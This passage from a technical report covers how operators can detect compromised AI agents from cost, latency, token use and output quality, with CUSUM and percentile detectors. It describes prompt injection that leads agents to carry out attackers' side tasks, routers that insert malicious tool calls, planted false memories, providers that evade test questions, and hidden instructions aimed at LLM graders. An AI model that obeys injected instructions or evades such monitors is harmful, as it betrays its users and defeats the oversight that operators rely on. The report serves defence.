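*Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) reports an even faster theft, a case from the security company CrowdStrike with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, or more than 1,600 per second. An operator who checks spending once a day would learn of either theft only after it had done most of its damage.

These requests don't have to pass through the victim's agents, so the logs of every run can look normal while the account's total rises. The clearest sign is a provider's bill that exceeds the usage in the company's own records. Stoll's colleagues at Berkeley had the same kind of mismatch in their accounts, of only 75 cents.

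The agents themselves may slow down when they share a quota with the thief. As Sysdig warned in TechRadar's *LLM services are being hit by hackers*, attackers who use up a quota can block the victim's legitimate use of the model. This has a recognisable effect on a run. The provider rejects some of the agent's requests, and the agent's software waits and tries again. If the provider rejects a share r of requests at random and the software waits w seconds after each rejection, a run with n model calls takes on average

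n·w·r/(1 − r)

seconds longer. With 20 calls, a wait of 10 seconds and half of all requests rejected, the delay is 200 seconds. The number of tokens in the run need not change, because the provider would usually not charge for a rejected request. The agent becomes slower without becoming more expensive, while the account as a whole becomes more expensive.

The same pattern could result from a company's own growth, if new agents use up a quota that was once large enough. Companies that have only recently adopted AI find it particularly hard to tell the difference because they have no reliable baseline yet. According to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, Google's chief threat analyst John Hultquist thinks that this is the best time for hackers to slip in unnoticed, because businesses are only beginning to work out how much AI they will use.

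Theft can also begin with too little usage to notice. Help Net Security describes a group that collected keys from public code repositories and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. In several other incidents, the victims' AI services were off until the intruders turned them on. Normal usage was zero, so any usage was suspicious, but someone had to be monitoring services the company did not use.

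A break-in may do worse damage than a high bill. In one of the intrusions, the attacker also searched the company's data tables for administrator passwords and carried out storage operations that investigators linked to data theft.

### Side tasks from injected instructions

Prompt injection adds the extra work to the agent's own run. In the earlier example of a growing prompt, ten model calls used 95,000 input tokens. A side task that needs three more calls raises the total to 143,000, so calls increase by 30 per cent and tokens by about 50 per cent.

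Evidence on whether real agents behave this way is hard to find. Researchers who test defences against prompt injection often report how much time and how many tokens the defence uses, but they rarely focus on how much the attack itself uses. Some of their results allow a rough comparison.

*AgentSentry* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. It tests a defence on AgentDojo, a set of tasks that measure how well agents resist injected instructions. The agent used Qwen3-Max, and the table shows the averages per run.

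| | Benign, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Benign, with defence | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 17.09 | 26.37 | 37.95 | 50.10 |
| Model calls | 4.49 | 4.53 | 8.04 | 9.59 |
| Tokens | 4,654 | 13,797 | 11,698 | 27,480 |

Without the defence, attacked runs took 54 per cent longer than benign runs and used almost three times as many tokens, but made only 1 per cent more model calls. An agent can request several tools in one output, so a side task does not always need another model call. An agent may also drop the user's task and do the attacker's instead, in which case the run may not take longer.

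The comparison has a serious weakness because the attacked and benign runs used different tasks. All 560 attacked runs came from AgentDojo's Workspace suite, while the 97 benign tasks came from the whole benchmark. If Workspace tasks involve longer documents, they would use more tokens even without an attack. The figures are consistent with injection having a large effect, but they cannot establish its size.

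A security improvement can look like an attack. On benign tasks, the defence added about 21 seconds per run because it replays parts of a run to check what caused the agent's actions. That is more than twice the difference between attacked and benign runs without the defence. An operator who installs such a defence would need to record a new baseline.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. It studies an attack in which one tool's description contains instructions that affect how the agent uses other tools. With a defence called Tool-Guard, the agent used about 1.22 million tokens across all AgentDojo tasks without the attack and 2.24 million with it. The paper gives these totals as 1.45 and 1.39 times those of an undefended agent, which implies that the attack nearly doubled the undefended agent's token use, from about 0.84 million to 1.61 million.

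But the token total also rose with Tool-Guard, by a factor of 1.84 compared with 1.92 without it. If most of the extra tokens came from carrying out malicious instructions, a defence that blocks those instructions should have reduced the increase by more. Some of the increase may come from the poisoned descriptions, since the model has to read them at each call. The total under attack may also include more runs, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

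Some indirect evidence suggests that side tasks use tokens. *AttriGuard* (2026) tests another defence that replays parts of a run, which should roughly double token use. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was smaller. The paper explains that the undefended agent was already using extra tokens on the injected tasks, which the defence stopped early. This seems plausible, but it is an interpretation of attacked runs, without a comparison to clean ones.

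The effect also varies between systems. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) reports excessively long run times or anomalous token use during tests of malicious skills, but only in some combinations of agent and model. A threshold that works for one agent may therefore fail for another.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run the same tasks equally often with and without an injected side task and reported steps, tokens and latency for both. Operators therefore cannot look up how much extra load to expect from prompt injection.

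### Delay from an intermediary

Many agents reach their model through an API router, a service that forwards requests to one or more providers. A router lets a developer use many models through one address and manage all the keys in one place. As *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains, the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider. The router can therefore read the full text of every prompt, response and tool call, and it could change a response without the agent being able to tell.

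*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers in which nine inserted malicious tool calls into responses and 18 abused credentials that passed through them. Two used adaptive evasion, changing their behaviour to avoid discovery. Abuse of a model account's credential would appear as LLMjacking, which would raise the bill but not necessarily change latency.

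Measurements of the delay that a malicious router adds are hard to find, so estimates have to start from how routers work. A model call through a router takes the network time on both connections, plus the provider's time and the router's processing time. A legitimate router also adds a second connection and some processing, so if an operator has always used a router, the baseline already includes this delay. If the router later becomes malicious, only its processing time has to change, and replacing a few words in a tool call could take milliseconds.

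The delay would be easier to detect if the router had to wait for the whole response before changing it. Suppose a model normally sends its first token after one second and finishes after 12. A router that held everything back until the end would raise the time to first token to about 12 seconds, although the total time would hardly change. If the router instead passed ordinary text on immediately and held back only the tool calls, the first token would arrive on time and the delay would appear as a pause later in the stream.

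If the router used another model to decide what to change, it could add seconds to a call. But if it altered only a few valuable responses, the average latency would barely change. An altered tool call would run on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions, and its effects could be more noticeable than the delay.

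## Drops in output quality as a sign of tampering

Tampering that barely changes an agent's speed or cost may still make its work worse. The agent may finish fewer tasks, state more falsehoods, break a required format or give different answers to the same question. The symptoms depend on what the attacker tampered with, and some serious compromises cause none of them.

### When an injected instruction displaces the task

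Task completion falls if an agent drops the user's task to follow a hidden instruction, or runs out of steps before it can finish both. Any output it produces may still be accurate and in the right format. If it completes both, the user gets what they asked for and has no reason to complain.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this with 40 tasks, such as debugging and system deployment, and 56 attacks. They hid the attacks in places an agent would look while working, including file names, configuration files and terminal output. The agent worked in an isolated container and issued one shell command per turn. Across 19 models, they collected 26,220 attacked runs without defences, and for 18 of the models they also ran each task once without an attack. A language model judged whether the agent had completed the task and whether the attack had influenced its actions. Test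 scripts checked completion separately.

For the 18 models with both clean and attacked runs, the judge's average completion score fell by about 10.5 points under attack, from 63.2 to 52.7 per cent. The test scripts showed a fall of only about four points for the same models, from 35.8 to 31.7 per cent. Including Claude 3 Haiku, which has no clean runs, lowers the judge's attacked average to 51.3 per cent.

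The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives the judge's figures for five of them.

| Model | Attacked runs compromised | Tasks completed, clean | Tasks completed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 92.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 92.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.8% | 77.5% | 62.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 75.0% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 92.5% | 69.3% |

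GPT-5 followed the attacker in about a quarter of attacked runs, but its completion rate did not fall. The rate rose slightly, though not meaningfully, since one task is worth 2.5 points with 40 clean runs. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a legitimate part of its task and carried them out alongside the user's request. An operator who monitored only task completion would have missed these compromises.

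Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its completion rate fell by 22.4 points, and compromise could explain at most 8.4 of them, even if every compromised run would otherwise have succeeded. Some of the rest may come from chance or a different mix of tasks, since each attack ran only on tasks with a suitable place to hide the instruction. Some attacks also replaced part of the original content, which could spoil a task even if the agent ignored the instruction. A drop in completion may therefore be a sign of an attack, but not necessarily a successful one.

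Defences can lower quality too. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro but cut the model's success rate on clean tasks from 89.5 to 54.4 per cent. This drop is more than three times the average loss from injection in *INFUSE*, so an operator should check for a newly installed filter before suspecting an intruder.

### When the agent works from false information

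Some agents store information from past sessions and retrieve it when a new question seems related. If an attacker plants a false statement in this memory, the agent can reason correctly from it to a wrong answer. The answers remain fluent and correctly formatted, and they may even be consistent, because the agent retrieves the same false statement each time.

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this on Aegis, an open-source memory system from Karunanidhi's own company. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the evidence for each question in a long chat history. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that asserted a false answer in ordinary words, such as that a user with 20 Spotify playlists had 15. The 360 false memories made up about 1.2 per cent of the stored history.

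Accuracy fell from 85 to 30 per cent. Aegis retrieved the 15 best-matching memories for each question, and a false memory always ranked first because its wording resembled the question. Aegis also screens new memories for malicious content. That screening caught 83 per cent of indirect injections in a separate test, but it rejected none of the 360 false memories, which contained no instructions. To detect a false count of the user's playlists, for example, a filter would need the correct count.

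The 55-point fall in accuracy depends on the attacker having poisoned every question in the test. If only 5 per cent of an agent's questions involved poisoned memories, the same loss on those questions would lower overall accuracy by 2.75 points. *MemoryDojo* (2026) also found that poisoning left task performance largely intact, though it impaired recall of harmless past conversations in three memory systems (A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0). It had no significant effect on recall in two others.

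Aegis has a second defence, which ranks memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of the channel they came from. With weights wₛ for similarity and wₜ for trust, a memory from the user's own conversation outranks an untrusted one unless the untrusted one is more similar by at least

0.7·wₜ/wₛ.

With the default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, this margin is 0.175, which is smaller than the false memories' advantage of 0.32, so the defence made no measurable difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy under attack to 47.5 per cent.

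In a test without any poison, where the true answers had arrived through an untrusted channel, accuracy was 4.2 per cent with the stronger setting, compared with 85.8 per cent with the ranking defence off. The agent said that it didn't know in 96 per cent of its answers. This suggests checking how the agent fails when accuracy falls. A rise in "I don't know" answers points towards missing or blocked information, whereas confident wrong answers make it more likely that the agent received false information.

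A tool that returns altered results can do similar damage without involving the agent's memory. An agent may choose the right currency tool, do the arithmetic correctly and present the result in the required format, but still give the wrong number because the tool returned a false exchange rate. A grader that compares the answer with the tool's output would miss the error, so the operator needs another source for the rate. Measurements that isolate this effect are hard to find.

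*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that agents may save corrupted tool results to memory as part of their normal operation, so wrong answers could continue after the operator has repaired the tool. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit.

### When a reseller supplies a different model

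A reseller can charge for an expensive model but supply a cheaper one. If the customer has not agreed to this, part of the agent is serving an unauthorised purpose. The cheaper model may still write fluently, follow the format and answer easy questions correctly. Performance is more likely to drop on tasks that need hard reasoning or recent knowledge. If the reseller swaps the model for only some requests, answers to the same question may also become inconsistent.

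In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They sent identical questions to the resellers and the official services, averaged three trials, and used a fingerprinting tool that infers which model wrote a set of answers. Of the 24 combinations of reseller and model, 11 failed the fingerprint check. When they tested the tool on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest services and missed 5 per cent of model substitutions.

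How much a model swap lowers output quality depends on the questions. The model one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini had the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen directly, it scored 42.9 per cent on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, almost the same as the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6 per cent. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Qwen scored 3.3 per cent and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4 per cent.

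A correct fingerprint doesn't guarantee normal quality either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model's fingerprint, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 83.8 per cent for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Conversely, two resellers' versions of GPT-5 had the fingerprint of the small model GLM-4-9B, yet scored only two to eight points below the real GPT-5 on AIME. A small model would be unlikely to come that close, so the fingerprint may have been wrong.

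In 17 of 48 comparisons, a reseller's response times also varied more than twice as much as the official service's. Switching between models could cause this, but so could retrying requests to an overloaded provider.

In a later audit of more recent models, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays (resellers that forward requests) offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked 25 questions per model, five times each, and compared the answers with fresh ones from the official services. Nine relays gave significantly less accurate answers for at least one model. In the worst case, a relay's Claude Opus 5 was right 41 per cent of the time, while the official model was always right. The relays were not a random sample, so nine in 20 is not an estimate for the whole market.

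When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 relay-model pairs had gained or lost a flag. One relay's GPT-6 Astra had matched the official model in the first round but was 25 points less accurate in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the prize had not yet been awarded. This would make sense if some requests went to an older model, but the test could not identify which model answered.

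Extra instructions are another possible cause. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5 gave 6 correct answers out of 40, and 20 out of 40 after Wu and colleagues removed an explicit instruction about refusing. Five relays also reported at least 4,200 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens and a relay's was 4,416. All five relays had accuracy flags in both rounds. A hidden prompt could explain both the tokens and the errors, though a relay could also report a false count. Either way, an operator who finds both lower accuracy and unexplained input tokens has more reason to investigate than one who finds only one of them.

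### Test tasks and trusted copies

Amazon's cloud guidance page *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* advises operators to monitor evaluation scores because a sudden drop can reveal a problem before infrastructure alarms do. AWS sells an evaluation service, and the page gives no figures on how often scores drop first. The advice is plausible for tampering that plants false memories or swaps the model, which may barely change the load on infrastructure. It would not have helped with the LiteLLM malware, which overwhelmed a laptop without changing any agent's answers.

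An operator can get such scores by regularly running a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Because the tasks stay the same, a drop in scores cannot come from users making harder requests. It can still come from a provider's bug or from gradual model drift, which RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* lists as a monitoring challenge.

The choice of tasks matters a great deal. Wu and colleagues started with 96 questions and tried each three times on the official models and three cheaper ones. They kept a question only if the official model answered it correctly at least twice and at least two of the cheaper models failed it at least twice. A similar method would help an operator avoid tests that a substitute could pass.

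Fixed tests can miss tampering. If they run in a separate account, the agent will not retrieve a user's poisoned memories. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) describes how a dishonest provider could recognise known test questions and send them to the real model, while sending everything else to a cheaper one. Changing the questions regularly and making them look like ordinary requests would make this harder. Even without such evasion, scores may barely change. In the same paper, a compressed version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 78.2 per cent for the original.

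An operator can check for tampering without knowing the correct answers by sending the same inputs to the suspect system and to a copy believed to be healthy, then comparing the outputs. *KBF* (2026) even uses questions that the real model consistently gets wrong, because a substitute may make different mistakes. In its tests, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

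*API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers don't all run a model in the same way, so some differences in output are innocent. It also notes that no single response can reveal that a provider is swapping the model for part of the traffic. Detection also depends on the substitute model. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with Claude Haiku 4.5's always triggered a flag. Replacing the same share with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same family as Astra, triggered one only 4 per cent of the time.

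A trusted copy must also not depend on anything the attacker may have changed. If the copy and the agent read the same poisoned documents, they may give the same wrong answer. For an agent with memory, the operator could restore a snapshot from before the suspected change and ask it the same questions.

### How many runs a small drop takes

Suppose an agent normally succeeds in 90 per cent of runs, and the operator wants to detect a fall to 85 per cent. The usual standard is a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power. If nothing has changed, the test raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, and if success really has fallen to 85 per cent, it detects this four times out of five. With success rates p₁ and p₂ and their average p̄, the number of runs needed before and again after the change is

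n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a drop in success rate from 90 to 85 per cent takes about 690 test tasks in the baseline group and another 690 in the comparison group. An operator who already has a baseline and runs 50 test tasks a day would need two weeks to collect the second group. The number of tasks needed grows quickly as the drop gets smaller.

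| Success before | Success after | Runs needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | about 3,840 |
| 90% | 85% | about 690 |
| 90% | 80% | about 200 |
| 85% | 30% | about 12 |

The last row matches the loss that Karunanidhi measured, so a dozen questions about poisoned topics would usually be enough to detect that loss. At the other extreme, detecting the gap on GPQA between GPT-4o-mini and its apparent substitute would take almost 14,000 answers from each model.

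The formula assumes that runs are independent. Repeated answers to the same question tend to share errors, so 690 runs of 25 questions provide less information than 690 different tasks. An operator can use fewer tasks by running each one on both the suspect system and a trusted copy. Tasks on which both succeed or both fail don't affect the comparison. If 6 per cent of tasks succeed only on the trusted copy and 1 per cent succeed only on the suspect system, about 220 pairs are enough to detect the same five-point difference. This advantage disappears if success on each task is random from run to run.

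### Graders make mistakes too

Fixed tests cover only the tasks someone thought to include. An operator can monitor real use by having an automated grader, often another language model, score a sample of live runs. AWS offers built-in graders for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and tool choice, and recommends adding custom ones, such as one that checks whether the agent did its assigned task.

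A grader that makes mistakes also hides part of any fall. If it passes a share a of good answers and a share b of bad ones, and a share p of answers are really good, the pass rate is

b + (a − b)·p.

If a grader passes 90 per cent of successful runs and 20 per cent of failed ones, a fall in the real success rate from 90 to 85 per cent appears as a fall from 83 to 79.5 per cent. Detecting it takes about 1,950 runs in each group, instead of the 690 needed with a grader that makes no errors.

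Errors of this kind are common in practice. Nguyen and colleagues compared the verdicts of their judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human labels of whether each run was compromised. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was only 0.53, and the judge tended to miss compromises. A panel of three models from different companies reached 0.92, but requires paying for three judgements per run.

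*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises benchmarks that decide whether an attack worked by matching exact text or function calls. An attack can achieve its purpose without producing the expected text, and a defence can stop the attack while leaving the agent unable to do its job.

An attacker may also be able to manipulate the grader. If the grader is a language model that reads the full run, it also reads any instructions hidden there, which might tell it to award a high score. If the grader's requests go through a malicious router, the router could change the verdict on the way back. And if the grader checks facts against the agent's own memory, it may mark a planted falsehood as correct. Operators can reduce these risks by sending the grader's requests along a separate route, giving it reference answers that the agent cannot change, and having people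 check a random sample of its scores. The sample should include runs with high scores, because an attacker would want the operator to ignore them.

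## Detecting a departure from normal, and what detection misses

An operator can measure latency, token use and cost without a grader, but still needs to know which values are normal and to choose a rule for deciding when a run, or a series of runs, has departed from them.

### Building a baseline

A coding agent that reads 200 files has little in common with a support agent that looks up one order. AWS warns that generic thresholds cause either false alarms or missed detections. The remedy is to build a separate baseline for each combination of task type, model version and set of tools.

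Changing only the model can greatly change how many tokens an agent uses. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran agents with eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On the same problems, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. A routine change of model could therefore shift the baseline more than many attacks would.

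An agent's running cost also depends on its effort setting and on how the task is described. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five programming tasks, with 12 versions of each task description, three levels of thinking effort and 15 repeats of every combination. The typical run cost $0.117 at low effort and $0.561 at maximum effort. Cutting a full description down to a bare user story raised the cost by about 30 per cent on average, and by 115 per cent on one task.

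Grouping tasks by how hard people think they are helps less. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7 per cent of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour.

Operators may also want to separate runs started by people from those started by agents. In the production workloads described in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), agents triggered 35.8 per cent of tasks. These tasks were lighter and arrived more evenly through the day, while user-triggered tasks followed working hours and varied more in size. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a baseline for an agent with memory should depend on both the kind of scenario and what the agent has accumulated.

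Dividing runs into more groups leaves fewer runs in each. Four task types, three models and two sets of tools make 24 groups. If a group contains n healthy runs, the chance that the next healthy run exceeds all of them is 1/(n + 1), so the operator needs about 100 runs in each group before the highest value marks the 99th percentile.

For a task type with no history, a test run gives a rough starting point. Smékal predicted a new task's cost under other descriptions and effort levels from one 11-cent run and the pattern of relative costs in four earlier tasks. The typical error was 36 per cent, compared with 161 per cent without the test run.

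Session length is a poor measure of latency because a session can stay open while its user thinks or goes home. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analyses a day of production records from three agents, whose sessions spent far more time idle than working. The operator can avoid this problem by timing each run and leaving out any wait for human approval.

### Why medians and high percentiles

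For each group, the operator records the median and high percentiles, such as the 95th and 99th. Averages are less useful because agent workloads have a long upper tail. The table shows tokens per step for two families of coding agents in *TraceLab* (2026).

| Tokens per step | Average | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, output | 690 | 252 | 1,671 | 6,571 |
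| Claude, added to the prompt | 8,479 | 857 | 5,342 | 232,206 |
| Codex, output | 415 | 184 | 939 | 3,508 |
| Codex, added to the prompt | 5,283 | 886 | 8,310 | 121,009 |

With Claude, the average number of tokens added per step was almost ten times the median, and more than 90% of steps added fewer tokens than the average. A few huge steps determine the average, so it can jump or fall even when nothing about the system has changed.

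*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) argues that monitoring averages creates false confidence, and it treats the spread within a category as a separate signal. This would help detect an attack that affects only some runs, because such an attack could widen the spread without changing the median.

### How much healthy runs vary

Bai and colleagues found that two runs on the same problem could differ by a factor of up to 30 in total tokens. On average, though, the most expensive of an agent's four runs on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

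Smékal measured how much the cost of a run varied between repeats with everything else held constant. The typical geometric standard deviation was 1.34, so roughly two-thirds of runs cost within a factor of 1.34 of the typical amount. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs should cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, fairly close to the factor of two that Bai and colleagues found for other models.

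A spread that works by multiplication is easier to handle on a log scale. If x is a run's token count, m is the median of ln x in the baseline and s is the standard deviation of ln x, the run's score is

z = (ln x − m)/s.

Smékal's spread gives s = ln 1.34, or about 0.293. A score of 1 means the run used 1.34 times the typical number of tokens, and a score of 2 means it used 1.34² times, or about 1.8 times, the typical number.

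The log scale treats small and large tasks alike. A side task that increases token use by 50 per cent adds 5,000 tokens to a run of 10,000 and 500,000 to a run of a million, but it raises ln x by 0.405 in both. Smékal's data support this treatment, since the spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to the average cost. Without the logarithm, rare huge runs would also inflate the standard deviation, so a real increase of 50 per cent might score close to zero.

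Taking logs doesn't always make extreme values fit a normal distribution. If the logs of Claude's output tokens per step were normally distributed, the median and 90th percentile in the table would imply a 99th percentile of about 7,800, fairly close to the measured 6,571. The same calculation for tokens added to the prompt gives about 24,000, a tenth of the measured value. Thresholds should therefore come from measured percentiles wherever there are enough runs.

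### A percentile threshold for single runs

The simplest detector checks one run at a time. It adds up the run's tokens, cost or working time and raises an alarm if the total passes a high percentile of the baseline for that run's group. These totals can only grow, so the alarm can come before the run ends. *TokenCast* (2026) forecasts a run's remaining tokens and updates the forecast as the run proceeds, without extra model calls. Such a forecast might allow an earlier warning.

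The choice of percentile sets the false alarm rate. A threshold at the 99th percentile flags one healthy run in 100, or ten a day for an agent with 1,000 runs a day. If token counts follow a bell curve on the log scale with Smékal's spread, that threshold is twice the typical number of tokens, and a threshold of z = 3 is 2.4 times the typical number and flags one healthy run in about 740.

This is enough to catch many resource-exhaustion attacks. Zhou and colleagues' malicious tool server increased output about a hundredfold, even when the answer stayed correct. In Dong and Lu's heaviest setting, the smallest measured rise in cost was almost threefold. A side task is harder to catch. In the earlier example, three extra model calls added about 50 per cent to a run's tokens, which gave a score of 1.4. If the side task raises every score by that amount, only about one affected run in 19 passes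 z = 3.

### A running total for each user or key

A thief with a stolen key can make thousands of requests of ordinary size. To catch this, the monitor adds up tokens or cost for each user or key over a fixed period. It compares the total with that user's or key's totals in comparable periods, such as other weekday mornings, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a high percentile of them. Some of the thefts described earlier took minutes, so the operator needs a short period as well as a daily one.

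Totals also reveal small increases that affect every run. Suppose each run costs a fraction d more than usual, and the standard deviation of one run's cost is a fraction c of its average. Over n independent runs, the total then exceeds its usual value by

d·√n/c

standard deviations. With c = 0.3, which matches Smékal's spread, a 20 per cent increase amounts to 0.67 standard deviations in one run and 3.3 in a total of 25.

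That calculation assumes a constant number of runs, but people run agents more on busy days. The operator can record the number of runs separately from the average per run. A stolen key mainly raises the number of runs, while an injected side task mainly raises the average. Giving each agent its own key also helps, because ordinary variation in a large agent's spending can hide unusual spending by a small one.

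### CUSUM for small, lasting shifts

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control. It accumulates evidence from run to run and forgets it when runs return to normal. After run t, with score z_t, the monitor calculates

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds h. The sum starts at zero. The allowance k is subtracted from every score, so a healthy agent, whose scores average zero, keeps pulling the sum back down. The max keeps a series of cheap runs from building up credit that would hide a later increase.

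If k = 0.5 and h = 5, and something raises the average score to 1.5, the sum grows by about 1 per run and passes 5 after about six runs. The table shows an invented example in which a typical run uses 100,000 tokens and the spread is Smékal's.

| Run | Tokens | Score z | z − k | Sum S | Single-run threshold, z = 3 (241,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142,000 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Passes |
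| 2 | 185,000 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | Passes |
| 3 | 126,000 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.6 | Passes |
| 4 | 174,000 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.0 | Passes |
| 5 | 151,000 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.9 | Passes |
| 6 | 160,000 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 6.0, alarm | Passes |

No run uses close to 241,000 tokens, but six runs in a row with fairly high token use are unlikely to be due to chance. An average score of 1.5 corresponds to 55 per cent more tokens, close to the effect of the side task above.

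If scores are independent and follow a bell curve, a standard approximation gives the average number of runs until an alarm as

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²),

where Δ is the average score minus k, and b = h + 1.166. When Δ is zero, the average is b². The table compares the results with the single-run threshold.

| Average score | Extra tokens | Runs until alarm, single-run threshold | Runs until alarm, CUSUM |
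|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy) | none | about 740 | about 940 |
| 0.5 | 16% | about 160 | about 38 |
| 1.0 | 34% | about 44 | about 10 |
| 1.5 | 55% | about 15 | about 6 |
| 3.0 | 141% | about 2 | 2 to 3 |

CUSUM raises slightly fewer false alarms here and detects moderate shifts several times sooner. Its advantage disappears for large shifts, so an operator would want both methods.

Real runs don't fit the formula's assumptions exactly. If a developer spends a week on one difficult project, the series of high scores would look like a lasting shift. A single extreme run could also trigger the alarm unless the operator caps every score at 3. If only one run in 20 contains the side task, the average score rises by less than 0.1, and CUSUM would need hundreds of runs to detect the change. A separate sum for each user, tool or data source would work better, because the affected runs might then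 be concentrated in one sum.

### Studies that look for anomalies in traces

A trace is the ordered record of a run's model calls and tool calls. Several studies have trained or tested detectors on traces, using different kinds of information.

In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) gave their detectors two measures of resource use, tokens and latency, along with features of the path, such as the number of steps and tools. Their traces contain faults rather than attacks.

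The other three papers study attacks. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared the content of tool calls with simpler metadata. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that use the shape of a run, the order of its tools or the content of its actions. Del Rosario (2026), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, fine-tuned a language model to judge the order and content of actions.

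| Study and data | Information behind the verdict | Bad runs caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, stock-market assistant | Tokens, latency, path, prompts (faults only) | 97.0% | 0.4% |
| Pathak and colleagues, research assistant | The same | 98.8% | 12% |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | Content of tool calls and responses | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, AgentDrift | Shape of the run | 79.5% | 28.4% |
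| Abbasi and colleagues, AgentDrift | Order of tools and shape | 68.2% | 4.5% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, AgentDojo | Whether each action serves the user's request | 88.3% | 3.8% |
| Del Rosario, 30 traces | Order and content of actions | 60% | 67% |

The false-alarm rates for Pathak and colleagues are calculated from their reported precision and error counts. Their detectors achieved excellent results on a task that the labels made easier than it sounds. Any trace in which an agent or tool ran more than once was labeled an anomaly, so a detector could find many of the anomalies by counting tool calls. Path features mattered most in their analysis, and latency ranked lower. Most of the anomalies the detectors missed were runs that took a wrong but short path and had values in the normal range.

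Zavrak's metadata consisted of the tool's name, a code derived from its arguments, and the length of the response, but not timing or tokens. He measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Metadata reached 0.64 and content 0.975 with the best classifier. Using the same tasks in training and testing inflated the metadata score to 0.898, because the detector had learned which tools belonged to which task.

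Detection based on content was weaker when the attacker changed only a tool call's input, for example by replacing one file path with another. In one test, a detector caught 37 per cent of these sessions, compared with 87 per cent when both input and output had changed. The clean sessions came from eight models and the attacked ones from a single model, so Zavrak could not rule out that the detector partly recognised the model's style.

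Del Rosario's model answered 74 per cent of multiple-choice security questions correctly, but it labelled none of the 15 benign traces as benign. It called ten malicious and five suspicious. One false alarm was triggered by a job that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. He blames the training data, in which about 90 per cent of the examples concerned attacks.

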